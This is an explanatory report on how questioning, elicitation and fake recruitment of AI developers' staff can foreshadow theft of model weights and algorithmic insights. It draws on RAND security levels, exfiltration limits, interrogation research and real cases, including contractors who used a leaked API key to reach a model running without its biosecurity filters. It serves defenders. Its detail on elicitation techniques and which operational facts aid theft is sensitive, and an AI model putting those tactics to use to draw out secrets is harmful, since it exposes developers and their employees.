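# Probing of AI developers' security as a warning sign of theft

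## What do thieves want from an AI developer, and why do they ask questions first?

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on models that some competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services would rather steal than build. Stealing a model is hard without knowing where the valuable things are kept, who can reach them and what would reveal the theft, and companies keep most of that secret. Thieves can try to find out by probing, which means asking about or testing an organisation's security to learn how it works or where it fails. A message asking an engineer how the company stores its models, a run of failed logins, or an employee's sudden interest in a system unrelated to their job may be probing.

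Probing matters to the people who defend AI developers because it happens before anything is stolen. They treat it as a possible indicator, meaning an observable behaviour that is more common before a theft or attack than otherwise. Auditors, customers, journalists and academics also ask how a developer protects itself, so a behaviour can meet this definition even if it nearly always comes from an honest person.

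Some probing doesn't look like a question about security. In elicitation, someone draws out information through ordinary-seeming conversation without the other person noticing the purpose. Some probing comes from insiders, meaning employees, contractors or suppliers who misuse their legitimate access. They already know much of what an outsider has to collect.

### What there is to steal

The best-known target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever steals a copy can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Producing a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) with a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less. Those prices are old, but training is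 still the expensive part. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, though RAND's researchers thought someone might infer it from the weights. A stolen copy doesn't include the filters and monitoring that a developer puts around its product.

Leading models have leaked before. RAND counted at least one irreversible case and arguably two, citing a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in early 2024.

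Algorithmic insights are unpublished techniques and know-how for building better AI, often short enough to pass on in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Three years at that rate is four and a half halvings, a saving of roughly 23-fold. A thief could not get all of that saving by stealing, because developers publish many of their techniques, but a few unpublished ones could still replace a lot of hardware.

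Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight gives them nothing to run but can improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication could have made any language model they trained much more usable. They would have needed chips, data and engineers to do this, though a thief without those might sell the technique to someone who had them.

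Credentials (passwords, access keys, staff accounts) are mostly a way to reach the other targets, but they are also valuable in themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026 through an outside tip. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the code that lets a program call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was running without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The path stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights, which, unlike a key, cannot be revoked once stolen.

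Business and government plans are the vaguest targets, and RAND's two studies do not cover them. Release dates, prices and unannounced abilities would help a rival time its own launch. A foreign government might care more about what a developer is building for its home government, or about results the developer has decided to withhold. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, according to the Greek news site Protothema. US authorities added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread, the site reported. A spy who learned what those discoveries were might not need the model that made them.

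### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

The protection these targets need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop the class of attack with the same number.

| Level | Attacker (OC) | Rough resources for one operation | Matching defence (SL) |
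|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access | Likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
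| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus the powers of a state | Likely stops most such operations |
| 5 | The strongest states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations |

The promised protection is weaker at SL5, the last row of the table, and RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that no developer could yet reach that level. They put insiders at the same level as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures differ. The 2026 study keeps the same attackers and defines a parallel set of levels for insights. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are in more danger.

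The scales are based on two lists of attack vectors, which are distinct methods of getting at an asset. The 2024 list has 38 vectors in nine categories, ranging from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. The July 2026 list, which covers insights, has 44 in the same categories. Most come from the first list, and six are specific to insights, including shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen), former employees, and elicitation.

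Both lists rest on the judgement of small groups of experts, about 30 interviewees for the first study and 20 participants for the second. The 2024 researchers looked for a real attack that used each method and found one for the vast majority. The feasibility scores are less well supported. They estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic defences. In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) gave amateurs a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, and the most capable states a more than 80 percent chance. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

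Neither list includes learning about a developer's defences as a separate method. The 2024 researchers included only steps that directly bring an attacker closer to the weights. They left out the rest of what security specialists call the kill chain, the full sequence of an attacker's actions, and most probing falls in the part they left out. The second list includes elicitation because the answer to a question can itself be the insight a thief wants. Elicitation belongs to the group of human approaches that worried the 2026 panel most.

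### The stages of a theft

In outline, a theft has five stages: choosing a target, learning about it, gaining access, copying the data, and moving the copy out of the organisation. Security specialists call the last stage exfiltration. Each stage depends on facts that a developer doesn't normally publish.

A thief can choose a company by reading the news, but choosing what to steal from it is harder, because its most valuable model or project may be unannounced. Thieves may therefore ask questions just to find out whether a project exists. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes how OpenAI protected the model it later released as o1. The project was called Strawberry inside the company, and staff could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance for it.

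Most questions belong to the second stage, when thieves want to know where the copies are stored, which teams work with them, and what would stop a theft. RAND's researchers advise anyone aiming for SL3 to assume that some attackers have "spent more time researching the system than its developers".

To gain access, a thief has to know whose account opens the system and whether anyone else must agree. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) describes two-party authorisation for access to weights, under which one stolen account is not enough. To copy the data, the thief has to know what form it takes when staff work with it, since some systems let people use a model without giving them the file. To get the data out, the thief has to know how much may leave, by what route, and who is watching.

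These facts also go out of date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, reported that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, that fewer accounts have standing access to systems containing weights, and that the company has retired some old infrastructure. A thief's notes from the previous winter would be wrong in several places, which is one reason to expect questions to resume after a developer changes its defences.

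Many attackers skip the learning stage. The amateurs at OC1 often try the same attack on thousands of organisations to see where it works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts rated several methods as feasible even for this group, including using exposed passwords and exploiting misconfigured systems, because these methods rely on the defender's mistakes and need little skill. A developer that notices no probing therefore can't conclude that nobody is attacking.

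### Twenty days or one conversation

The size of model weights helps the defender. RAND's 2024 study put the storage needed for the leading models in the terabytes. Suppose, for illustration, that a weight file takes up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and the developer lets no more than 100 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold it. Stealing the file then takes at least 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 days, and longer if legitimate traffic uses part of the allowance. If someone notices the theft at the end of the second day, at most a tenth of the file has been stolen. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take at least 200 days.

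Anthropic caps the flow of data out of the environments where it keeps model weights, and its security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. In 2025 the company called the caps preliminary and expected to lower them over time, until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before somebody noticed. A year earlier, RAND's experts had disagreed about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and barely inconvenient for honest users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

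A thief who faces those 20 days gains little from knowing that a cap exists, since Anthropic has announced it. The useful facts are the size of the cap, what sets off an alarm, and who checks the alarms and how quickly. Very few people know these facts, and most who do work on the security team.

Some insights are bulky, such as a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea like that could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A limit on outgoing data would not detect such a leak, and the defender would have no separate copying stage to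 interrupt, because the thief would learn about the idea and steal it in the same conversation.

### Where protection stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. By RAND's definitions, a company at SL3 can probably stop criminals but can't be sure of stopping a capable state. A company slightly below SL3 can't be sure of stopping insiders either.

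Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports her remarks and adds that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level. According to Protothema, OpenAI responded that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection.

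RAND meant the levels as a rough calibration tool, not a certificate, so two competent assessors could rate the same company differently. The rating also concerns weights, which are easier to contain than insights. It describes a company's exposure to theft and doesn't show that theft has occurred. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), pointed out that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

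Higher levels of security require measures that slow research down. Rosen listed isolating systems from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. A few days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that pre-training of the company's next model would start in January instead of November, partly to improve the protection of weights. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments, to protect what it calls algorithmic secrets. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied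 with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

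## Which questions suggest a planned theft or attack?

Most of what a thief or attacker needs to learn about a developer falls under a few subjects. Honest people ask about all of them too, so a question's subject is only a reason to look more closely.

### What thieves and attackers ask about

Corporate customers often ask where a developer keeps its model weights. A bank, for example, may have to tell its regulator which country the servers are in and which cloud company runs them, and it needs no more detail than that. A thief needs to know which system holds a finished model or which teams keep working copies. The question becomes worrying when the asker wants this further detail but has no decision that depends on it.

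Questions about who has access and who approves it are more worrying when the asker has no request to make and wants names, such as those of the person who approves requests or their stand-in. The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), a guide for American defence staff, includes requests for "company personnel information" among the warning signs in foreign visitors who come through joint ventures or internships. New engineers also ask about access, because they can't start work without it, and so do critics inside a company. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that some OpenAI staff took security concerns to the company's leaders and board, starting before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. One problem was that anybody who could open the company's code could see the technical details behind many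 of its projects.

Questions about a company's logs are more concerning when the asker wants to know what the logs miss or at which hours nobody reads them, and when the asker would rather the security team didn't hear about the conversation. Staff also ask what the company logs because they care about their privacy, and engineers ask because they need the logs to trace faults. Engineers planning maintenance ask when a system is quiet, but they want the people who watch it to know about the work.

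Someone who has to send a large dataset to a partner ought to ask how data may leave the company, and most security teams would rather get that question than discover the transfer afterwards. The same question is worrying from someone with nothing to send, especially if it concerns how much can leave before an alarm goes off. Information can also leave without crossing the network. The Justice Department (2026) accuses a Silicon Valley couple of photographing hundreds of computer screens that showed confidential information from Google and a second company. Prosecutors allege that on the night before the pair travelled to Iran in December 2023, one of them took about 24 photographs of the other's work screen. Nobody could steal terabytes of model weights that way, but a few photographs might reveal an algorithmic insight. Questions about where staff may carry phones are therefore relevant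 too, although nearly everyone who asks them only wants to keep their phone with them.

Questions about a third person's debts or grievances are worrying when the asker barely knows that person and keeps returning to what they work on. Recruiters and journalists also want to know who is unhappy at work, and friends ask each other about money. But according to the Center for Development of Security Excellence, an intelligence officer assessing a possible recruit looks for weaknesses to use as leverage, including gambling, drink or drugs, adultery and financial problems. The recruit doesn't need much access, because someone junior may gain access later or lead the officer to better-placed colleagues. The centre's example is Wen Chyu Liu, a convicted trade-secret thief who recruited at least four current and former co-workers and bribed one with $50,000 in cash. A stranger's interest in an engineer's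 hotel also deserves scrutiny. Conference organisers need to know when a speaker lands, but the centre warns of hotel-room intrusions at conferences.

Questions about rooms and calendars sound even less related to security. An employee arranging a meeting for twelve people needs to know which rooms are big enough. The Associated Press's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026 and accused of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room. According to the complaint, he also repeatedly asked a productivity tool about calendars, the addresses of OpenAI's buildings, and its meeting rooms and how many people each could hold. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code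 or customer data, but the conversations in the room were valuable in themselves.

Few people have a good reason to ask for an executive's home address or a guard's shift hours. A courier might ask for the address, but an assistant at the office can take the parcel. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes an attack on an executive's home. Prosecutors allege that in April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of an AI company's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and tried to break its glass doors with a chair. Police found him with a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and purported addresses for several of them. The department did not say how he got the addresses. He may never have asked anyone at the company,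 in which case employees had no question to report.

### Where curiosity ends

American police and intelligence agencies have a written definition of a suspicious question, which is part of a standard for sharing reports of behaviour that may be linked to terrorism. The latest version is the Justice Department's *Information Sharing Environment-Suspicious Activity Reporting (ISE-SAR) Functional Standard* (2023). The Nationwide SAR Initiative's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Indicators and Examples* lists the definitions from the 2015 version alongside real cases.

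"Eliciting information" means questioning people or otherwise seeking information "at a level beyond mere curiosity" about an event or about particular aspects of a building's purpose, operations or security procedures. "Testing or probing of security" means deliberately interacting with or challenging installations, staff or systems in ways that reveal physical, personnel or cybersecurity capabilities. Either activity must also be of a kind that would make "a reasonable person" suspect terrorism or another crime. "Eliciting" in this standard is broader than elicitation in the usual sense because it includes blunt questions as well as those disguised as small talk.

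The standard doesn't define how much interest goes beyond curiosity, but its entry on surveillance exempts casual interest, such as a tourist's, and professional interest, such as an engineer's. A tourist's interest is usually shallow, while an engineer's can be very detailed but stays close to the job. By analogy, a person goes beyond curiosity by wanting more detail than a casual asker could use, on a matter that isn't their work. Under the reasonable-person condition, a receptionist's unease isn't enough unless a sensible person who knew the same facts would share it.

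In one of the Initiative's cases, a man who wasn't a passenger asked a tour bus driver about the vehicle's fuel capacity and where and how often it refuelled. In another, a man at a shopping centre asked a guest-services employee how much security the property had. When security staff confronted him, he switched to asking about hiring a wheelchair, then left before anyone could identify him. Testing security doesn't require any conversation. One person walked into a hotel, set off the fire alarm about two minutes later by discharging an extinguisher in a stairwell, and returned to the lobby before leaving. The Initiative gives no outcome for these cases, so they show only which behaviour alarmed people enough to report it. The man who asked about the bus may have been planning nothing.

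Both definitions fall under a heading for activity that may be criminal or innocent and needs more information. Misrepresentation is grouped separately, with defined crimes such as theft and attempted intrusion. It covers using false information or documents to misstate one's affiliation and so conceal possible illegal activity. A pretext (a false identity or reason for asking) can therefore count for more under the standard than the question itself.

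Under a memo from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2009) on an earlier version of the standard, agencies were not to report activity that the First Amendment generally protects unless "articulable facts and circumstances" supported their suspicion. The rule applies to government agencies, but a company can adopt it by expecting employees who report a question to explain what was odd about it, beyond the fact that it concerned security.

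### Features that raise concern

Asking for narrow operational detail is one sign an employee can point to. The man at the tour bus wanted quantities, places and times. The Center for Development of Security Excellence likewise warns of "detailed and probing questions about specific technology" at trade shows. Such detail is useful to someone who plans to act, while someone who wants to understand or judge a system usually needs only the general principle. Experts are an exception, since an engineer at a conference may want as much detail as a spy would.

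Questions about current security gaps suggest a planned theft or attack more strongly than questions about general design. The design of a developer's access controls changes slowly, and companies publish parts of it. Information about an alarm that is out of order this week is useful only briefly, so it mostly attracts people who plan to act soon. This is based more on reasoning than on evidence, since neither the SAR Initiative nor the defence centre specifically lists questions about current gaps as a warning sign. Security staff also routinely ask about gaps, and other employees who come across one should report it, which is easy to distinguish from asking around for gaps.

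The easiest sign to check is often a mismatch between the question and the asker's job. The defence centre's examples include visitors who want information outside the scope of the approved discussion, and candidates for laboratory posts whose work doesn't fit the host's field. In the OpenAI case, the Associated Press reported that Alfozan had no authority to enter the conference room. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors accuse him of using AI tools to identify rooms used by executives, government officials and business partners. NDTV reports that he used an employee tool to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

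Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his interest may have been innocent. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting, describes him as the company's only Saudi employee and says he hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended, so he might well have wanted to know about a visit by the minister's officials. But prosecutors say he repeatedly asked OpenAI's tool Codex about meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. After one visit, he allegedly sought any internal context about it, such as messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. His lawyers call him an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Curiosity could explain many of the queries, but he is also accused of recording meetings, which sets the case apart.

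A question that doesn't fit the asker's role is a weaker warning sign in companies where people routinely read about each other's projects. If anybody with access to the code can see the details of many projects, as the former OpenAI staff described, an engineer who asks about another team's work is behaving normally. The same question would stand out if only a cleared group were allowed to discuss the project.

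People also hide who they are or why they want the information. The defence centre lists business cards that don't match a stated affiliation, requests that don't identify the end user (the person or organisation who will finally get the information or product), and hints that the third party behind a request is "classified" or otherwise sensitive. Some concealment is normal in business. Recruiters, for example, often withhold a client's name until a candidate shows interest, but a false answer to a direct question about identity is harder to excuse than no answer.

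Persistence after a refusal is a similarly weak indicator. The centre mentions visitors who grow irate when staff deny them information, people who return to the same trade-show booth several times, and correspondents who assure the recipient that security is nothing to worry about. Journalists also need to persist after a refusal to find out much, so persistence alone fits honest work too. The list also includes askers who tell the recipient to disregard the request if it would cause a security problem. Since both pushing and politely backing off appear as indicators, the asker's manners don't separate thieves from anyone else. Going round a refusal is more informative, for example by asking a colleague who doesn't know that someone has already declined to answer.

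That last behaviour is a simple form of accumulation, in which answers from several people together reveal something none of them would have disclosed. No single listener can observe it, because each hears only one question, which may show none of the other features.

All six features describe what a person asks and how they ask it. Several of the defence centre's indicators instead describe the person, such as having a foreign address, being a student or consultant, or never having met the recipient. These may help an American contractor on a classified programme, who has little reason to expect messages from strangers abroad. An AI developer with customers around the world gets such messages every day, so a filter based on these indicators would mostly catch foreign students and customers.

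### Two subjects, each asked about twice

An academic writing about AI security might ask a developer whether more than one person must approve access to its weights. This question concerns general design, and Anthropic has answered it publicly by describing its two-party authorisation. Someone else might ask which two people are approving requests this weekend. The answer would be a pair of names that is correct for only two days and doesn't help anyone study the design. If the asker also claims to belong to a team that has never heard of them, the question combines operational detail, a present circumstance and a false identity.

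The weekend question can still be innocent. An engineer whose training run fails on a Saturday may need to know who can approve access that day. The engineer has a task that explains the question, uses their own name and can ask in the company's normal channel, all of which a colleague could confirm within minutes.

Questions about logging can differ in a similar way. A customer's auditor might ask how long the developer keeps records of who opened the customer's data, because the audit requires a figure. The answer helps someone investigate an intrusion after it has happened. A person with no connection to the company might ask an employee whether anyone reads security alerts overnight while the company replaces its monitoring system. That answer is mostly useful before an intrusion, either to the intruder or to the staff responsible for making sure someone reads the alerts.

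If the employee declines to answer, the auditor can go back to the customer's contact at the developer, who can refer to a contract. The outsider can't do this, and trying another employee the next day would add persistence to the warning signs already present. The auditor's question still doesn't prove honesty, because a patient thief might ask only questions of that kind, and their wording would then give no warning.

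### Five people, one question each

Suppose that over two weeks in December, a developer's staff each get one of the following questions, on different days and from what look like different people.

| Person asked | Question | Ordinary reason for asking | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Which team looks after finished models? | A recruiter is filling a similar job | The team whose accounts matter most |
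| Receptionist | Is the head of that team in the office next week? | A supplier wants a meeting | A week when the usual approver is away |
| Team assistant | Who is covering for the head? | Somebody has a form to sign | The person likely to approve requests that week |
| IT support worker | Has the new monitoring system gone live yet? | People who do the same job compare notes | Whether the defences are in the middle of a change |
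| Facilities manager | Will the building be open over the holiday? | A contractor is planning a visit | How many people are likely to be around |

None of the five answers is very sensitive on its own, and most employees would give them without much thought. Together they reveal which team guards the models, who will make decisions while its manager is away, and that the change of monitoring and the holiday fall in the same period. The person asking then knows roughly what the defences will look like at their weakest, though nobody at the company knowingly disclosed this.

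Each employee's answer seems harmless because it doesn't expose the models by itself. If the company has 8 teams that might hold the models, 10 managers who might approve requests, and 52 weeks in which cover might be thin, there are 8 × 10 × 52 = 4,160 combinations of team, approver and week. Learning only the team leaves 520 combinations, learning only the approver leaves 416, and learning only the week leaves 80. Learning all three leaves one.

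The security team will probably miss the connection between these questions if employees rarely report them. Suppose each of the five employees has a one-in-five chance of reporting the question, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. But a single report of a recruiter asking about teams looks unremarkable. The security team needs at least two reports to notice a connection, and the chance of that is about 26 percent. If each employee had a one-in-two chance of reporting, it would rise to about 81 percent.

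An internal assistant, an AI tool that searches and summarises company documents for staff, could answer most of the five questions in one sitting. It would also record the questions together in one user's history. In the OpenAI case, investigators could compare Alfozan's queries about rooms, calendars and Saudi meetings, which is much harder to do with five conversations with colleagues in corridors.

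Two or more reports can also mislead. A large developer deals with recruiters, suppliers and contractors every week, and in some weeks five honest people will ask these five questions by coincidence. Reports from the same fortnight about the same team are a reason to look for something that connects the askers, such as the same phone number or the same fake employer. Without such a link, the analyst who assembled the table may have read a plan into unrelated questions.

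## How do outsiders get answers from a developer's staff?

The receptionist and the facilities manager in the example above each answered a plain question. Outsiders can also get answers without asking for them, often by making remarks that most people want to respond to. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) teaches staff at defence contractors to recognise common elicitation techniques like this, and the largest AI developers now give their own staff similar warnings.

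### Techniques and the habits they exploit

Outsiders can get information by saying something false on purpose, because people tend to correct mistakes. For example, someone at a conference dinner might describe a company's training method wrongly, and one of the company's engineers might respond by explaining the real method. Researchers may be especially prone to this because correcting errors is a large part of their job. The engineer may later remember winning a small argument without remembering that they disclosed anything.

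In bracketing, the outsider suggests a high figure and a low one and waits for the listener to pick a point between them. This exploits the feeling that a rough answer gives nothing away. Suppose the outsider guesses that between 20 and 100 people work on a project, and an employee replies that it's nearer the low end. Without naming a number, the employee has narrowed the plausible range from 80 people wide to perhaps 20.

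Outsiders can flatter staff, because people enjoy talking about work that somebody admires. Flattery also works on modest people, who may deflect the praise by naming the colleagues who did the hard part. Outsiders can also share something that sounds secret, so that the listener feels obliged to share something back. The outsider may have made the secret up, in which case they give away nothing real.

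Counterintelligence training covers several more techniques of this kind. An outsider can talk as if they already know the whole story, which makes staff see little point in keeping quiet. They can also pretend to know nothing, which appeals to people who like to teach, or openly doubt what they hear, which makes people want to prove their point. An employee with a grievance against their manager may need only a sympathetic listener to start talking.

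People also get things wrong, praise each other's work and swap gossip in honest conversation, so an employee can't identify a spy from the technique alone.

### What experiments have found

Much of the research on elicitation starts from Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War who used friendly conversation to get Allied prisoners to talk. Prisoners often tried to work out what an interrogator wanted and withhold it, but saw little point in hiding what he already knew. Scharff therefore began by telling them what he knew, and offered statements for them to confirm or deny instead of asking questions. When he heard something new, he treated it as unimportant or already known, according to CREST, a British centre for security research.

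The psychologists Simon Oleszkiewicz, Pär Anders Granhag and their colleagues turned Scharff's habits into a set procedure and ran experiments comparing it with the direct approach, a mix of open-ended and specific questions. *Eliciting human intelligence* (Oleszkiewicz, 2016) reports three of these experiments. Participants received information about a planned terrorist attack and then played informants who would share some but not all of it.

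In the first experiment, 60 people spoke to an interviewer by phone. The Scharff technique drew out more new information than direct questions did. People interviewed with the technique thought they had revealed less than they had, while those asked direct questions thought they had revealed more than they had. In the next experiment, 119 people were interviewed in person and were free to lie. One group heard correct claims, and another heard a mix of correct and incorrect claims. The correct claims drew out more new information than either the mix or direct questions. The last experiment had 200 participants, who differed in how willing they were to talk and how much they knew. The technique again did better overall, particularly with the less cooperative participants.

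The second experiment's result seems to conflict with the warning about deliberate errors. If people can't resist correcting a false statement, the mixed claims should have worked well. But these participants had a reason to hide things and could leave errors uncorrected, whereas a researcher at dinner usually has no such reason. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the official advice, but that part of the advice rests more on the experience of intelligence officers than on laboratory evidence.

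Luke (2020) concluded in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique* that the technique elicits more new information, makes the interviewer seem better informed and leads people to underestimate how much they have revealed.

The technique doesn't yield more information in every study. Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017), in *Eliciting information from human sources*, trained half of a group of 64 Norwegian police officers who handle informants, and the trained officers collected more than the others. But in a similar test of 37 Norwegian military intelligence officers, trained and untrained officers collected about the same amount. Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman, in *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, also found no difference in quantity among 180 people who prepared in groups of three and were then interviewed individually. In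 both studies that found no difference in quantity, however, people questioned with the technique underestimated how much they had revealed.

For a developer, that misjudgement may matter more than the amount disclosed, because an employee who thinks they disclosed nothing has no reason to tell the security team about the conversation. The participants who had worked in threes also overestimated how much the others in their group had revealed. If the same happens among colleagues, an employee may talk freely because they assume someone else has already revealed the same information.

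How far these findings apply to an engineer at a reception is uncertain. The participants knew they were being interviewed and wanted something from the interviewer, who was their chance of safe passage out of the country. The engineer has no such reason to talk, which should make them harder to draw out, but doesn't know they are being interviewed, which should make them easier. The evidence is also limited because the same few researchers ran most of the experiments.

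Knowing about the method may not protect people much. Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020) advised half of 120 participants to resist it by thinking carefully about what the interviewer already knew and offering only that. Participants without the advice gave an average of 1.65 pieces of information the interviewer already had, and those with it gave 1.62. The advised participants understood what to do but were no better at guessing what the interviewer knew.

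### Why RAND's experts put people first

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their ranking of threats to algorithmic insights largely on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, and ten more contributed in writing. Participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which means getting information through people. RAND lists seven methods under that heading: bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates, leverage over a whole organisation through investments or legal ties, former employees, and elicitation. The experts thought human intelligence was highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

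The openness of AI research makes it easier for outsiders to elicit information. Researchers are used to discussing methods with strangers, and many don't know exactly which details their employer considers secret, since companies publish some techniques and withhold others. At a poster session, researchers stand beside a summary of their work and expect technical questions from strangers. People are less careful at the dinner afterwards. The field is also so complicated that an outsider can give a plausible reason for asking about almost anything. Remote work removes some accidental safeguards, such as turning to a colleague and asking whether they really sent that email.

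The panel was better qualified to judge spies than to judge researchers. RAND lists four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one AI researcher. The panel was also divided over measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or company culture.

Its members did agree about compartmentalisation, which means sharing sensitive research only with the people who need it. Engineers can't let slip what they haven't been told, even if they are no more discreet than before.

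### Conferences, consulting fees and peer review

Figures on how outsiders approach staff come mainly from the defence industry. American defence contractors must file a suspicious contact report when someone appears to seek unauthorised access. Submitting a résumé was the most common method in the collection attempts reported for fiscal year 2024, at 28 percent (DCSA, 2026). Exploiting experts accounted for 21 percent, and exploiting business activities such as partnerships and supplier relationships for 16 percent. Email was the channel for 32 percent of all approaches.

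DCSA sees a shift from technical attacks towards human ones, but its percentages cover only incidents that contractors noticed. A company always knows when it receives a résumé but may never detect an intruder in its network, so the share of human approaches is probably too high. The most sought-after technologies were in aeronautics and software, and AI developers may attract a different mix. The agency attributed 43 percent of incidents to East Asia and the Pacific, so a developer that was suspicious only of Chinese contacts would miss many of the others.

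"Exploitation of experts" includes paid consultations and requests to review a scientific paper. Both give outsiders a respectable reason to ask detailed questions. Consultants want to earn their fee, and answering only in generalities feels like poor service. Reviewers have a duty to explain what is wrong with a paper, and their explanations can reveal more than they seem to. If a reviewer writes that a method stops working on large models, the paper's authors may conclude that the reviewer's employer has tried it. Participants in RAND's workshop considered knowledge of what doesn't work worth protecting, since it spares a rival the failed attempt.

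Conferences are useful to outsiders partly because they open several of these routes. Someone can hear an engineer's talk, praise it afterwards, and follow up a week later with an invitation to consult. Each step is normal in academic life, and most people who take all three are colleagues interested in the subject.

### Recruiters who aren't recruiting

Even an engineer who never goes to conferences probably has a profile on a professional networking site. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint bulletin on fake recruitment by China's military intelligence services. The officers posed as recruiters and consultants for front companies based outside China and used thousands of adverts, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*.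 ABC News' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* reports that they advertised posts such as defence analyst on sites including LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then pressed candidates for information that wasn't public. Some offered hundreds or thousands of dollars through payment platforms or in cryptocurrency, according to *Transnational repression* by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

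The bulletin was mainly about government and military staff. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) also covers other people with access to classified or privileged information. Few AI engineers hold a security clearance, but American officials believe China wants to recruit them too. ODNI's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025) lists AI and machine learning among the fields in which China tries to recruit American experts.

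Outsiders often start with a harmless request. *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage*, the law firm Steptoe's summary of remarks by the FBI's counterintelligence chief, describes online consulting companies that ask for a research paper or policy analysis and later ask for classified data or a company's proprietary information. By then the employee has accepted money and may find it awkward to stop. The fake recruiters also use AI-generated identities and write flawless English, so employees can no longer count on clumsy wording to expose them.

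A fake job interview is a good way to elicit information because candidates expect to talk about their achievements in detail. Most employees don't tell their employer when they are looking for another job, so a developer is likely to receive few reports of these interviews, even if its staff are otherwise good at reporting.

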